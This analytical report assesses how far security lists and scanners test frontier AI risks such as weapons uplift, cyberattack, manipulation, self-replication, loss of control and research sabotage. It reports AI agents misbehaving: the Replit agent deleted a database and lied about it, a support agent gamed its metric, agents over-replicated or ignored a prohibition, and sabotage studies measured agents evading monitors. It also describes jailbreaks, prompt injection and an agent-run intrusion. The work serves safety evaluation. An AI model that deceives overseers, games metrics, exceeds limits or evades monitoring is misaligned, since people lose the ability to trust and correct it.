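The two coders agree on 34 of the 40 pairs, or 85%. But most pairs in a crosswalk don't match, so coders will often agree by chance. Someone who marked every pair "no match" without reading it would agree with Coder B on 33 pairs, or 82.5%.

Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

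kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each coder says "match" for 7 of 40 pairs (17.5%) and "no match" for 33 (82.5%). If they chose independently, both would say "match" 0.175 × 0.175 = 3.1% of the time and "no match" 0.825 × 0.825 = 68.1% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore about 71.1%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.48, which is only about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1).

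In raw counts, the two coders agreed on only 4 of the 10 pairs in which at least one of them found a match. A board member who received Coder A's crosswalk would see 7 matches, 3 of which Coder B had rejected.

Forty pairs is also a small sample. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this kappa is 0.10 to 0.86, so the true agreement could be poor or very good. If the two lists are short enough, coding every pair is better than coding a sample.

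The coders should record their answers to the five questions as well as their verdicts, because the answers show which questions they disagreed on. If all six disagreements came from the cause question, the definitions of "attacker" and "user" need revising. If they came from the severity question, the coders may have interpreted the framework's minimum severity differently. They should test the revised rule on new pairs, since they already know the answers to the old ones.

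Cisco's approach is a useful guide for the written rules. For each category in its taxonomy, Cisco writes a "constitution" that defines the scope, settles hard cases, and gives examples of what does and doesn't belong. Cisco argues that no human can keep all of this in mind for every decision, so it has an AI model apply the text. A model could also serve as a second coder here, but comparing two runs of the same model would not be a fair test of agreement, because both would tend to make the same mistakes.

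## Judge coverage of weapons, cyberattack and manipulation

In the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation domains, frontier frameworks mainly address people using a model to harm others. The cause under the five questions is therefore "a user" in all three domains, and the victim is "the wider world". The coder must then check whether a security list or scanner tests for the same misuse.

OWASP, ATLAS and the wider taxonomies are lists that contain no tests, so their verdicts below assume a scan that tests only what their entries describe. Scanners get a separate verdict because some of their probes test for things that none of the lists include. A shared word counts even if it appears only in a list's descriptions, since a reader who searches the report could find it there as well as in the entry names.

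### Which lists mention weapons

None of the names of the twenty entries in OWASP's two lists or of ATLAS's 16 tactics refers to CBRN weapons. Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming for AI agents, summarises every entry in the 2026 LLM list without mentioning such weapons. An attack scenario in the full OWASP guide could still involve one, but that wouldn't change the verdict, because the entry containing it would still describe a weakness in an application.

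The OWASP entry closest to weapons risk is Prompt Injection, since a jailbreak can get weapons advice out of a model. But a tester could cover that entry thoroughly with requests for profanity alone. ATLAS fits slightly better because its Impact tactic includes using an AI system for harm. An analyst could file a weapons case there, but a tester working through the matrix would have no particular reason to write a weapons prompt.

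Two wider lists do include CBRN weapons. Cisco's 25 categories of harmful content include "Weapons / CBRN Risks", and NIST AI 600-1, the American standards body's profile of risks from generative AI, lists CBRN as a separate risk. Cisco's category is for sorting outputs so that a company can monitor or block them, and Chang and colleagues considered how feasible each kind of content is to detect. NIST's risk concerns easier access to weapons information and design capabilities. That is closer to what a frontier developer wants to know, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do.

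According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, Appendix A of the guide maps all ten entries to other standards, including the NIST profile, AI 600-1. That mapping does not by itself establish CBRN coverage. It starts from OWASP's entries, so NIST's CBRN risk could appear only alongside one of them. A row linking it to Prompt Injection, for example, would mean that a successful injection can lead to weapons advice, not that anyone had tested the advice. A scan that used only harmless injections would still satisfy the OWASP entry.

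### Why a refusal does not measure uplift

The scanner tests that come closest to this domain, such as Giskard's CBRN probe, send a request and check whether the target goes along with it. Whether the target goes along and whether it could help are separate facts, and they can combine in four ways:

| | The model could help | The model could not help |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | The scan records a pass, and the danger returns if someone gets around the refusal. | The scan records a pass, and there was no danger to begin with. |
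| It answers | The scan records a failure, and the answer may give real uplift. | The scan records a failure, but the answer is wrong, or any search engine would have given it. |

A scan report shows how often a model refuses weapons prompts, but not how much it knows about weapons. Suppose one model knows a great deal of virology and refuses 99% of weapons prompts, while another knows almost none and refuses half. The scan would rank the first model as much safer. That is probably right for a casual user, but the first model is more dangerous in the hands of a patient attacker with a working jailbreak.

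A detector can't easily fill in the missing columns. Telling a correct laboratory protocol from a plausible but wrong one requires expert knowledge, and most detectors look only for signs of refusal or harmful content. Even an expert judge would be grading only the text, and a novice with a correct protocol might still fail because of contaminated samples or clumsy pipetting.

Measuring uplift therefore requires an experiment with people. In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, 153 novices worked with either language models or the internet only. The success rate was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with the internet only, a measured uplift of −1.4 percentage points.

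These percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, and an uplift of 6 points would have almost doubled the novices' success rate. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

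The result also comes from mid-2025 models, which are much weaker than current ones. And it concerns novices, so it has little bearing on Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which is about a well-funded team with recent PhDs.

The trial still measured whether language models help novices do laboratory work, which a scan can't measure. If a scanner had found the same models willing to answer every laboratory question it asked, its report would have listed only failures. It wouldn't have shown that the trial found no significant difference in how many novices finished the work, or that there were some signs of partial help, with the novices who had language models succeeding somewhat more often in four of the five tasks.

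| Source of the tests | Verdict for CBRN weapons | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, both lists | Absent | No entry concerns such weapons, and a scan can test every entry without mentioning them. |
| MITRE ATLAS | Absent | "Use for harm" could include a weapons case but does not call for one. |
| Wider taxonomies (Cisco, NIST AI 600-1) | Partly covered | The subject, cause and victim match. A test of Cisco's category scores answers, and neither list sets a catastrophic minimum. |
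| Scanner tests | Partly covered if a CBRN probe ran, otherwise absent | The probe shows whether the target goes along with a request, which is evidence about safeguards and not about uplift. |

garak's past-tense and future-tense probes need a closer look before they count towards the last row. Their prompts about creating weapons fall within the domain only if the weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale, so the coder has to read the prompts in the log.

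### Attacks on a model and attacks made with one

Most of the confusion about cyberattack comes from the word "security", which OWASP uses for the security of an application that contains a model. OpenAI uses its Cybersecurity category to track whether a model could help someone break into other people's systems or do so by itself.

Several OWASP entries cover an attacker who uses hidden instructions to make a company's email assistant forward someone's inbox. OWASP's lists have no entry for an employee who asks the same assistant for a program that steals a rival firm's passwords. If the employee needs a jailbreak to get an answer, OWASP covers the jailbreak but not the request itself.

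OWASP's Improper Output Handling entry is only an apparent exception. According to Respan, it now includes insecure code that coding assistants produce at scale. Attackers could exploit such code, but it results from the model's mistake, since the user wanted secure code. CyberSecEval's tests for insecure code measure the same kind of mistake, despite the tool's name.

Cisco's content categories are closer to the frontier domain. Its malware and exploits category includes ransomware and code that attacks previously unknown flaws. Its cyber abuse category includes guidance on breaking into networks, stealing credentials and coordinating denial-of-service attacks. Chang and colleagues point out that the line between teaching and enabling can be subtle, because a defender testing a network needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker. A scanner that counts every answer about network penetration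 as a failure will therefore penalise a model for helping defenders.

### From a malware prompt to a whole network

garak's TopLevel probe asks for a virus or for code that takes control of a computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures something far more demanding. It uses a cyber range, a practice network built for attack, on which a model has to complete 32 steps in sequence. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version finished 6 of 10.

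The length of the sequence is what separates this from a malware prompt. If every step were equally hard and independent of the rest, the chance of finishing would be the chance of completing one step, raised to the power of 32:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often try again after a mistake. They still show how tests of single steps can mislead. Two models that scored 90% and 96% on isolated tasks would look nearly the same in a scan report, but the 96% model would finish the range about eight times as often.

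Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer version was better, because two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Even one unaided finish still shows that a model *can* complete the practice network. It is harder to infer that the model could succeed against the "many well-defended systems" in OpenAI's Critical threshold, because that depends on how closely the practice network's defences resemble real ones.

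### What Anthropic's misuse records add

Another weakness of malware prompts is visible in records of how attackers use models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the accounts' activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue on which MITRE based ATLAS, and recorded 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics.

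Every action had a place in the catalogue, which is complete coverage by the usual measure, but that coverage didn't show which accounts were dangerous. The most common activity was malware development, which 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) used a model for. This kind of preparation was about as common among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest-risk ones. Lateral movement, in which an intruder moves between machines on the same network, was much rarer, at 54 accounts (6.5%). Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

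A scanner's malware prompts therefore test the activity that least distinguishes a serious attacker from an ordinary one. Help for an attacker inside a live network is harder to test with a single prompt, because the right next command depends on the result of the last one. This is a reason to test it in a cyber range, which simulates a network.

The number of techniques was also a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it explains roughly 7% of the variation in scores. The clearest example is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts.

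GTG-1002 was unusual because it connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a set of hacking tools and let the agent run much of the operation. The agent mapped services exposed to the internet, used a flaw in a web server to get into the internal network, collected keys and credentials, and used them to go further. People set the strategy and directed the final download of the stolen data. ATT&CK has an identifier for each of these techniques, but none for an AI agent that chains them and decides what to try next.

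Anthropic added its own risk score to capture what the list of techniques left out. The score has three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, reflects the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, reflects how far the model and its interface could enable the harm.
- Impact, worth up to 30, reflects the actual or potential consequences.

Security teams traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, reasoning that an attack fails if any of the three is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and the case is overlooked, while addition gives 50 and someone investigates. However, the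 sum doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The score calls for some caution because Anthropic designed it and Claude graded the technical skill of the people behind the accounts. The scoring also gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, so accounts that involve those activities score higher partly by design. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also selected accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and these accounts may not be typical of all misuse.

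These objections don't make the technique count a good measure of risk. GTG-1002's break-ins were real, whatever score it received, yet counting techniques would have placed it among dozens of medium-risk accounts. A vendor that advertises how many ATLAS techniques its scanner tests is offering a similar count.

| Source of the tests | Verdict for cyberattack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, both lists | Same word but a different risk | "Security" means the security of the application and its owner. |
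| MITRE ATLAS | Partly covered | Most techniques are attacks on AI systems, but the Impact tactic includes using one to attack others. |
| Wider taxonomies (Cisco) | Partly covered | Malware and cyber abuse match the subject and cause, but a test scores single outputs. |
| Scanner tests | Partly covered if a malware or exploit probe ran, otherwise absent | The probe tests one early stage of an attack, and a refusal hides the model's ability even there. |

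A coder who compares only the names of OWASP's entries would write "absent" in the first row, because the word "security" appears in the list's description but in none of the twenty names. Under either verdict, a scan does not count as measuring offensive ability.

### Misinformation and manipulation

OWASP's Misinformation entry, the one a reader worried about propaganda is most likely to notice, is about reliance on a model's errors. In the 2023 list it was called Overreliance, which emphasized users who trust a model too much. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from the previous edition, gives hallucination as a major cause and lists security breaches, damaged reputations and legal liability among the results. In the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the error may also mislead an automated workflow or another agent, with no person involved.

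Harmful manipulation, as Google DeepMind and the EU Code describe it, is almost the reverse of hallucination. The output does what its user intended, and the harm comes from its effect on other people's beliefs or behaviour, even if every statement in it is true. A campaign could pick out true stories about crimes by one ethnic group and send each voter the one most likely to frighten them, and a test for hallucination would pass every message.

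The remedies differ as well. OWASP's advice on misinformation includes grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and having the model check claims before it acts. This is sound advice for a company whose chatbot invents refund policies, but it would also help a propagandist, because accurate, well-sourced messages are harder to rebut.

Among the agentic entries, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation comes closer to covering manipulation, because it describes an agent whose confident explanation persuades an operator to approve something harmful. But the person misled is normally the one running the agent, while the frontier safety frameworks address a user who uses a model to manipulate the public or people who make high-stakes decisions.

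Security lists do use the word "manipulation", usually to mean manipulation of the model. OWASP's Excessive Agency covers damage that follows from "manipulated outputs". ATLAS's Impact tactic includes manipulating an AI system. Chang and colleagues sort Cisco's 19 attack objectives into three groups, one of which, "common manipulation threats", consists of ways to manipulate an AI system.

Cisco's content categories are more useful here because they include disinformation, social division, and scams, which cover output that someone could use against the public. A scanner that prompts a model for a fake news story about a candidate is testing for a real form of misuse, but it scores only the text, not how many people it would persuade.

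Researchers need human participants to measure how persuasive an AI system is. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

Donations are a strong measure because giving away money takes more commitment than changing a survey answer. The comparison with experts also provides a baseline, which scanner results for propaganda prompts lack. The baseline is demanding, since most people who want to sway an election can't have a debate champion speak to every voter.

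The study does not show that the models meet Google's threshold. Asking for a donation isn't a high-stakes setting in Google's sense, and people who agree to take part in an experiment may listen for longer than people who get an unwanted message. A campaign's total effect also depends on how many people it can reach, which neither a scan nor a persuasion experiment measures. If a model held a million conversations and changed one vote in 200, it would change 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close local election but far too few to decide most national ones.

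| Source of the tests | Verdict for manipulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, both lists | Same word but a different risk | "Manipulated" refers to the model's outputs, and Misinformation concerns errors that nobody wanted. |
| MITRE ATLAS | Same word but a different risk | The adversary manipulates the AI system. |
| Wider taxonomies (Cisco) | Partly covered | Disinformation and related categories match the subject, but a test scores the text and not its effect on people. |
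| Scanner tests | Partly covered if a probe asks for disinformation or propaganda, otherwise absent | Probes for false claims and invented software packages test accuracy. |

The phrase "use for harm" in ATLAS could include propaganda as well as weapons. A team that tested propaganda under that tactic could raise its rating of ATLAS to "partly covered" for its own scan if it kept the prompts as evidence.

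### How far refusal tests support a safety case

People who sell or run scanners can reasonably reply that testing whether a model refuses harmful requests tests part of the developer's safety case. Developers claim that safeguards keep their best models' dangerous abilities away from the wrong people, not that the models are incapable of harm. OpenAI's "High" level requires such safeguards before release, and Anthropic has promised to keep its filters against weapons requests at least as strong as they are now.

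This is correct, and it is why several of the verdicts above are "partly covered" and not "absent". It applies most strongly to failures, because one detailed and accurate answer to a weapons prompt proves that the safeguards have a hole, which a developer would want to know about immediately. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these particular prompts didn't get past the safeguards.

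The value of a pass depends on what an attacker would have to do next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful project needs 20 pieces of help, each attempt to get one has a 1.6% chance of success, and a monitoring system catches 1% of attempts. The attacker needs about 20 / 0.016 = 1,250 attempts. The chance of making that many without being caught is 0.99^1,250, or roughly 1 in 300,000. Safeguards that sometimes fail can therefore still support a strong safety argument.

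If a jailbreak, once found, works on every later request, the attacker needs about 63 attempts to find it and 19 more for the remaining pieces of help. The chance of escaping notice is then 0.99^82, or about 44%. The refusal rate in a scan report could be the same in both cases. A count of failures per heading doesn't show whether a jailbreak works on other requests, so a tester who wants to support a safety case should try each working jailbreak on many of them.

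A scan that scores one reply at a time also misses some safeguards. Anthropic found the 832 banned accounts through both automated systems and human investigation, and it is now developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack autonomously. Testing these safeguards means acting like an attacker for days, with the developer's permission, and measuring how long it takes someone to notice.

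Refusal isn't always the right response, either. Anthropic automatically blocks ransomware development on its most capable models, but it uses a verification programme to handle riskier requests that defenders might also make. A verified security firm and an anonymous user could therefore scan the same model and get different refusal rates, even when the safeguards work as intended. The problem is worse for manipulation, because a request for a moving speech about immigration looks the same whether it comes from a speechwriter or someone running ten thousand fake accounts.

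The scan is also limited as evidence because it tests only the customer's product, and an attacker might not use that product. The same model may be available elsewhere without the customer's filters, or someone may steal its weights. The developer's safety case has to cover all of these routes, while even a perfect score on the customer's scan is evidence about only one of them.

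## Judge coverage of self-replication, loss of control and AI research sabotage

The model itself is the cause of self-replication, loss of control and AI research sabotage. Most of OWASP's entries and nearly all of ATLAS don't cover these risks, because they describe someone attacking an AI system. The two OWASP entries that could plausibly cover them are Excessive Agency, from the LLM list, and Rogue Agents (ASI10), from the agentic list.

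### What Excessive Agency measures

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition keeps this definition. Taken literally, the definition includes a model that works against its operators, although OWASP gives hallucination and prompt injection as the common triggers.

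However, the entry's three root causes are all mistakes by the developer. An application has excessive functionality if the model can call tools it doesn't need, and excessive permissions if those tools can do more than the job requires. It has excessive autonomy if major actions go ahead without anyone's approval. In OWASP's example, hidden instructions in an incoming message cause an assistant that summarises email to forward private information from the user's inbox. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads mail, a login that only permits reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

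None of these fixes changes the model. A tester could often find all three faults by reading the application's settings, and the findings would be the same if the developer replaced the model with a far more dangerous one. The entry is still useful for containing a bad model, because an agent that can't create servers will find it harder to copy itself to one. But a frontier evaluator also needs to know whether the model would try to copy itself and whether it could get around the restriction.

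OWASP and OpenAI also use the word "autonomy" differently. In OWASP's entry it means that nobody has to approve an action, while OpenAI's research category of long-range autonomy concerns a model's ability to keep working without help. An application can have excessive autonomy in OWASP's sense even if its model can barely finish a two-step task. For loss of control, Excessive Agency therefore gets the verdict "same word but a different risk".

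### The case for Rogue Agents

ASI10 has a much better claim to cover these risks. When Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced the agentic list, they described rogue agents as showing "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which is close to the language of a frontier safety framework. The slides in Sotiropoulos's *Agentic Security* (2026) add that such agents may evade monitoring, collude and self-replicate. The slide that mentions self-replication is labelled "Release Candidate", but security companies describe the entry in similar terms. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, for example, describes an agent that uses a system for setting up new machines to create unauthorised copies of itself.

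The entry doesn't require an attacker either. In the Replit case, its standard example, the agent invented a maintenance task before it deleted the database. According to the slides, Replit's chief executive said the agent then "hid it and lied about it". Zealynx, a software auditing company, argues that "rogue" means misaligned rather than malicious. It describes a support agent whose owner judges it by the number of tickets it resolves, and the agent closes tickets after giving partial answers.

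Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from another security company, explains why this is new for security teams. Ordinary controls check whether an agent has permission to act, but a rogue agent can do harm entirely within its permissions. The lesson therefore recommends kill switches, quick revocation of credentials, and monitoring for agents that try to start extra copies of themselves. A frontier developer worried about losing control of a model would want these measures too.

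A vendor could reasonably argue from this that a thorough test of ASI10 amounts to a test for loss of control and self-replication. That argument is strong enough to rule out rating the OWASP lists "absent" in either domain. Whether they rate higher than "partly covered" depends on the ASI10 entry's severity, how the entry treats cause, and the tests that scanners run for it.

### What ASI10 leaves open

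PointGuard AI assigns a higher severity to agents that spread themselves or run in critical deployments. But none of these descriptions sets a minimum like OpenAI's 50 deaths or billion dollars of damage, so a failure under ASI10 could be as minor as a support ticket closed too early. Sotiropoulos's slides call the Replit deletion a "catastrophic failure", though it destroyed one company's database and the frontier frameworks use "catastrophic" for much larger harms. Snyk's real-world comparison is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software made unintended trades. The loss was ruinous for the firm but less than half of OpenAI's minimum.

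The descriptions also combine compromised agents with agents that become misaligned without outside influence. Sotiropoulos's slides refer to an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised", and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* refers to agents "drifting or being compromised". Snyk's definition mentions only malicious or compromised agents. Its lesson describes drift at length, through a fictional indexing agent that gradually widens its own task and hides security advisories because few people open them. But the drift starts when the agent reads a poisoned document, so a coder would have to record an outside attacker as the cause.

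Someone has to stop the agent whether a poisoned document or a misaligned model caused the behaviour, so the difference may not matter much until after the incident. Deleting the document and restoring the agent's memory should fix the problem if the document was the cause. If the model is misaligned, the restored agent will have the same fault, and so may every other agent that runs on the model.

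Sotiropoulos seems to regard apparent deception as a kind of error. One slide is headed "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie" and links such behaviour to over-optimisation and to OpenAI's research on hallucination. That may well explain Replit. But a test for errors could miss a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test.

What a scanner runs under the heading matters most for the verdict. Promptfoo runs four groups of tests for ASI10, which it calls plugins, and three of them also appear under other agentic entries:

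| Promptfoo plugin for ASI10 | Other agentic entries that use it |
|---|---|
| excessive-agency | ASI02, Tool Misuse |
| hijacking | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack; ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| rbac (role-based access control) | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| goal-misalignment | None |

A team that has already tested the other nine entries therefore gets only one new plugin from ASI10. Promptfoo combines the four plugins with two strategies, a jailbreak and "crescendo", which escalates gradually over a conversation. Both put pressure on the agent from outside. The page's attack scenarios are also written from a defender's perspective. In them, someone impersonates an approval agent, redirects a workflow to make fraudulent payments, or floods the system with agents. No plugin name in the set refers to self-replication or concealment.

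The documentation for ConstantX, a tool that tests agents in a sandbox, excludes much of the entry. ConstantX checks whether an agent can run code through unauthorised channels, but it doesn't cover drift, reward hacking or self-replication because they require observation over a long deployment. It also doesn't cover an agent that "strategically passes evaluation". One small tool's limits don't prove much about other tools, but any scan that takes only a few hours will have trouble detecting behaviour that takes weeks to develop.

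### Testing whether a model can copy itself

Frontier evaluators usually divide self-replication into steps that they can test safely. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in April 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover four abilities that a model would need:

- It must obtain resources such as money and computing power.
- It must get its own weights out of the developer's systems.
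- It must install and start a copy on another machine.
- It must keep that copy running for a long time.

The five models Black and colleagues tested could rent cloud machines and extract weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models were improving quickly.

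Each model had ten attempts at a task, so the scores are higher than single-attempt success rates would be. The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time, since 1 − 0.93^10 is 0.52. Giving models ten attempts is a sensible way to look for hidden ability, but a real attempt at replication might not allow nine failures, since any one of them could alert the developer.

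The institute later reported that the best models' success rate on component tasks like these had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It cautioned that success in simplified tests does not mean that a model could replicate itself under real conditions. A model that completed each of the four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only about 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. Models have advanced a good deal since 2025, so neither RepliBench's conclusion nor the 60% figure should reassure anyone about current models.

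These evaluations measure capability, because the evaluator tells the agent what to do. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether agents would copy themselves too often without being told to copy themselves. They ran 21 models as agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can start and stop copies of a program. In one task, the agent had to keep an online service's response time under 50 milliseconds during a surge in requests. Adding a few copies of its own service was a reasonable solution.

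Zhang and colleagues checked whether each agent noticed the overload, decided to add copies, created at least one, and confirmed that the service had recovered. They also counted the copies and defined the "overuse rate" as the share of trials in which an agent created more than the task needed. A combined risk score multiplies the replication success rate by the average of the overuse rate and a rescaled total of copies, so a model scores highly only if it both replicates and creates too many copies. Each model had ten trials per task. The table gives some of the results for the overloaded service.

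| Model | Trials with replication | Trials with overuse | Copies in ten trials | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct | 100% | 100% | 66 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 20 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0.05 |

The first and last models would have scored the same on a test of capability alone. GPT-4o over-replicated in only one trial, so it looks nearly as restrained as Claude if the copies aren't counted. But that trial must have produced at least 20 new copies if two per trial were enough, as Claude's figures suggest. More than half of the 21 models showed a pronounced tendency to over-replicate.

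The behaviour behind that finding is less alarming than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as an agent copying its weights, code and software environment to other machines without human supervision. But in the overload task, an agent replicated by using a standard command to add copies of its service inside a cluster that its operator had given it. An agent that starts seven copies when two would do has wasted its owner's money, but it hasn't escaped. Claude's result of zero in ten trials is also consistent with a true overuse rate of up to 26%.

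The overuse rate can also fail to show that an agent ignored a prohibition. In one variation, the instructions asked the agent to fix the service but forbade it to use cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials, but its overuse rate was zero because it made no more than the task needed. The instructions conflicted, so it is hard to say what the agent should have done.

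Despite these weaknesses, both evaluations address the right subject, and scanners have nothing similar. Self-replication appears as a risk on a security list, but scanners do not test for it.

| Source of the tests | Verdict for self-replication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, both lists | Partly covered | Descriptions of ASI10 include agents that copy themselves, but set no minimum severity. |
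| MITRE ATLAS | Same word but a different risk | In the technique LLM Prompt Self-Replication, an attacker's prompt spreads through a model's outputs, while the model stays where it is. |
| Wider taxonomies (Cisco) | Absent | The objective for agents that fail without an attacker covers excess authority, drift and reward hacking, but not copying. |
| Scanner tests | Absent | Neither garak nor Giskard has a test named for it, Promptfoo's ASI10 set has none, and ConstantX excludes it. |

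### Predicting loss of control from its parts

Nobody can safely test for loss of control directly, because a test that produced it would leave people unable to stop the system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the conditions that would have to occur together for control to be lost. The idea comes from theories of crime, which explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control.

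| Factor | What it measures | Aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Whether the model pursues aims that people did not intend | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, pro-AI bias, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Whether it can carry out those aims | Autonomy, cyber capability, CBRN threats |
| Monitoring evasion | Whether it can continue despite oversight | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

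The framework measures the 13 aspects with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and multiplies the three factor scores. With invented scores of 0.6 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion, the result is 0.048. Multiplication makes sense if loss of control requires all three factors. But it also means a model could cut its total by three-quarters by deliberately scoring 0.2 instead of 0.8 on the capability tasks. Guru and colleagues added the parts of their misuse score to reduce the risk of overlooking a case in this way.

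To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues ran 400 test cases in contained environments. The cases covered four kinds of risk, such as covert scheming and several agents cooperating to get around restrictions, with five scenarios for each risk and 20 versions of each scenario. Another model, GPT-4.1, reviewed what the agent had done. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and GPT-4.1 missed it. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84.

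That is a strong correlation. Its square is 0.71, so differences in the score account for about 71% of the variation in failure rates among these models. With only 13 models, however, the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.54 to 0.95, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 90%. The interval also assumes that the models are independent, but five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and may share strengths and faults.

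The correlation fell to 0.57 when each data point was one model in one scenario, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. A developer could use the score to decide which of several models to examine first, but it would be much less useful for predicting what a particular model will do in a particular situation.

The scenario design probably helps the score too, because each scenario combines one aspect from each factor, so the score and the test share some elements. The prompts also push the agent towards failure. One gave it a persona that treated alignment as something that reduces capability, and another instructed it to keep an unauthorised copy of malicious code. A model that follows such instructions has failed in an important way, but it hasn't misbehaved unprompted.

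A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the risk. If three models failed in 2%, 4% and 6% of cases, their scores could have the same correlation with failure as if they had failed in 20%, 40% and 60%. None of the 13 models caused an actual loss of control, so the researchers could compare the score only with staged failures, and it doesn't show how likely a real loss of control is.

The framework does support one conclusion that matters for a scan report, which is that testing capability alone can miss differences in how often models fail. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, largely because the two differed in monitoring evasion. The effect of reasoning is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that it increased misaligned motives in Qwen models, while Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced excess copying in an earlier generation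 of the same family. The two studies measured different things, and with ten trials per model, chance could have affected the results considerably, so they don't justify treating a "thinking" mode as either a safeguard or a warning sign.

| Source of the tests | Verdict for loss of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, both lists | Partly covered | ASI10 includes misaligned agents that evade monitoring, but mixes them with compromised agents and sets no minimum severity. |
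| MITRE ATLAS | Same word but a different risk | In the tactic Command and Control, an attacker communicates with systems that the attacker has compromised. |
| Wider taxonomies (Cisco, second version) | Partly covered | Goal Drift and Reward Hacking start with the model, but neither requires harm on a catastrophic scale. |
| Scanner tests | Partly covered if a misalignment test ran without an attack; same word but a different risk if it ran only with a jailbreak; otherwise absent | With a jailbreak, the cause is the person applying it. |

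### Testing for sabotage of AI research

The frontier frameworks describe two risks from models that do AI research: sabotage, where the model secretly does the research badly, and dangerous acceleration, where it does the research so well that AI advances faster than people can keep it safe. Dangerous acceleration can happen even when the model is doing exactly what its developer asked.

To test whether AI agents can carry out sabotage, evaluators have instructed them to do it. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov et al., 2025) gave agents ordinary tasks from many kinds of work, each paired with a hidden harmful task, while another model watched for suspicious behaviour. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed both tasks without detection 27% of the time. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (Ward et al., 2025) focused on machine-learning engineering and found that agents made meaningful progress on tasks that required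 them to sabotage a project. Monitoring models were good at noticing sabotaged code but worse at recognising deliberate underperformance.

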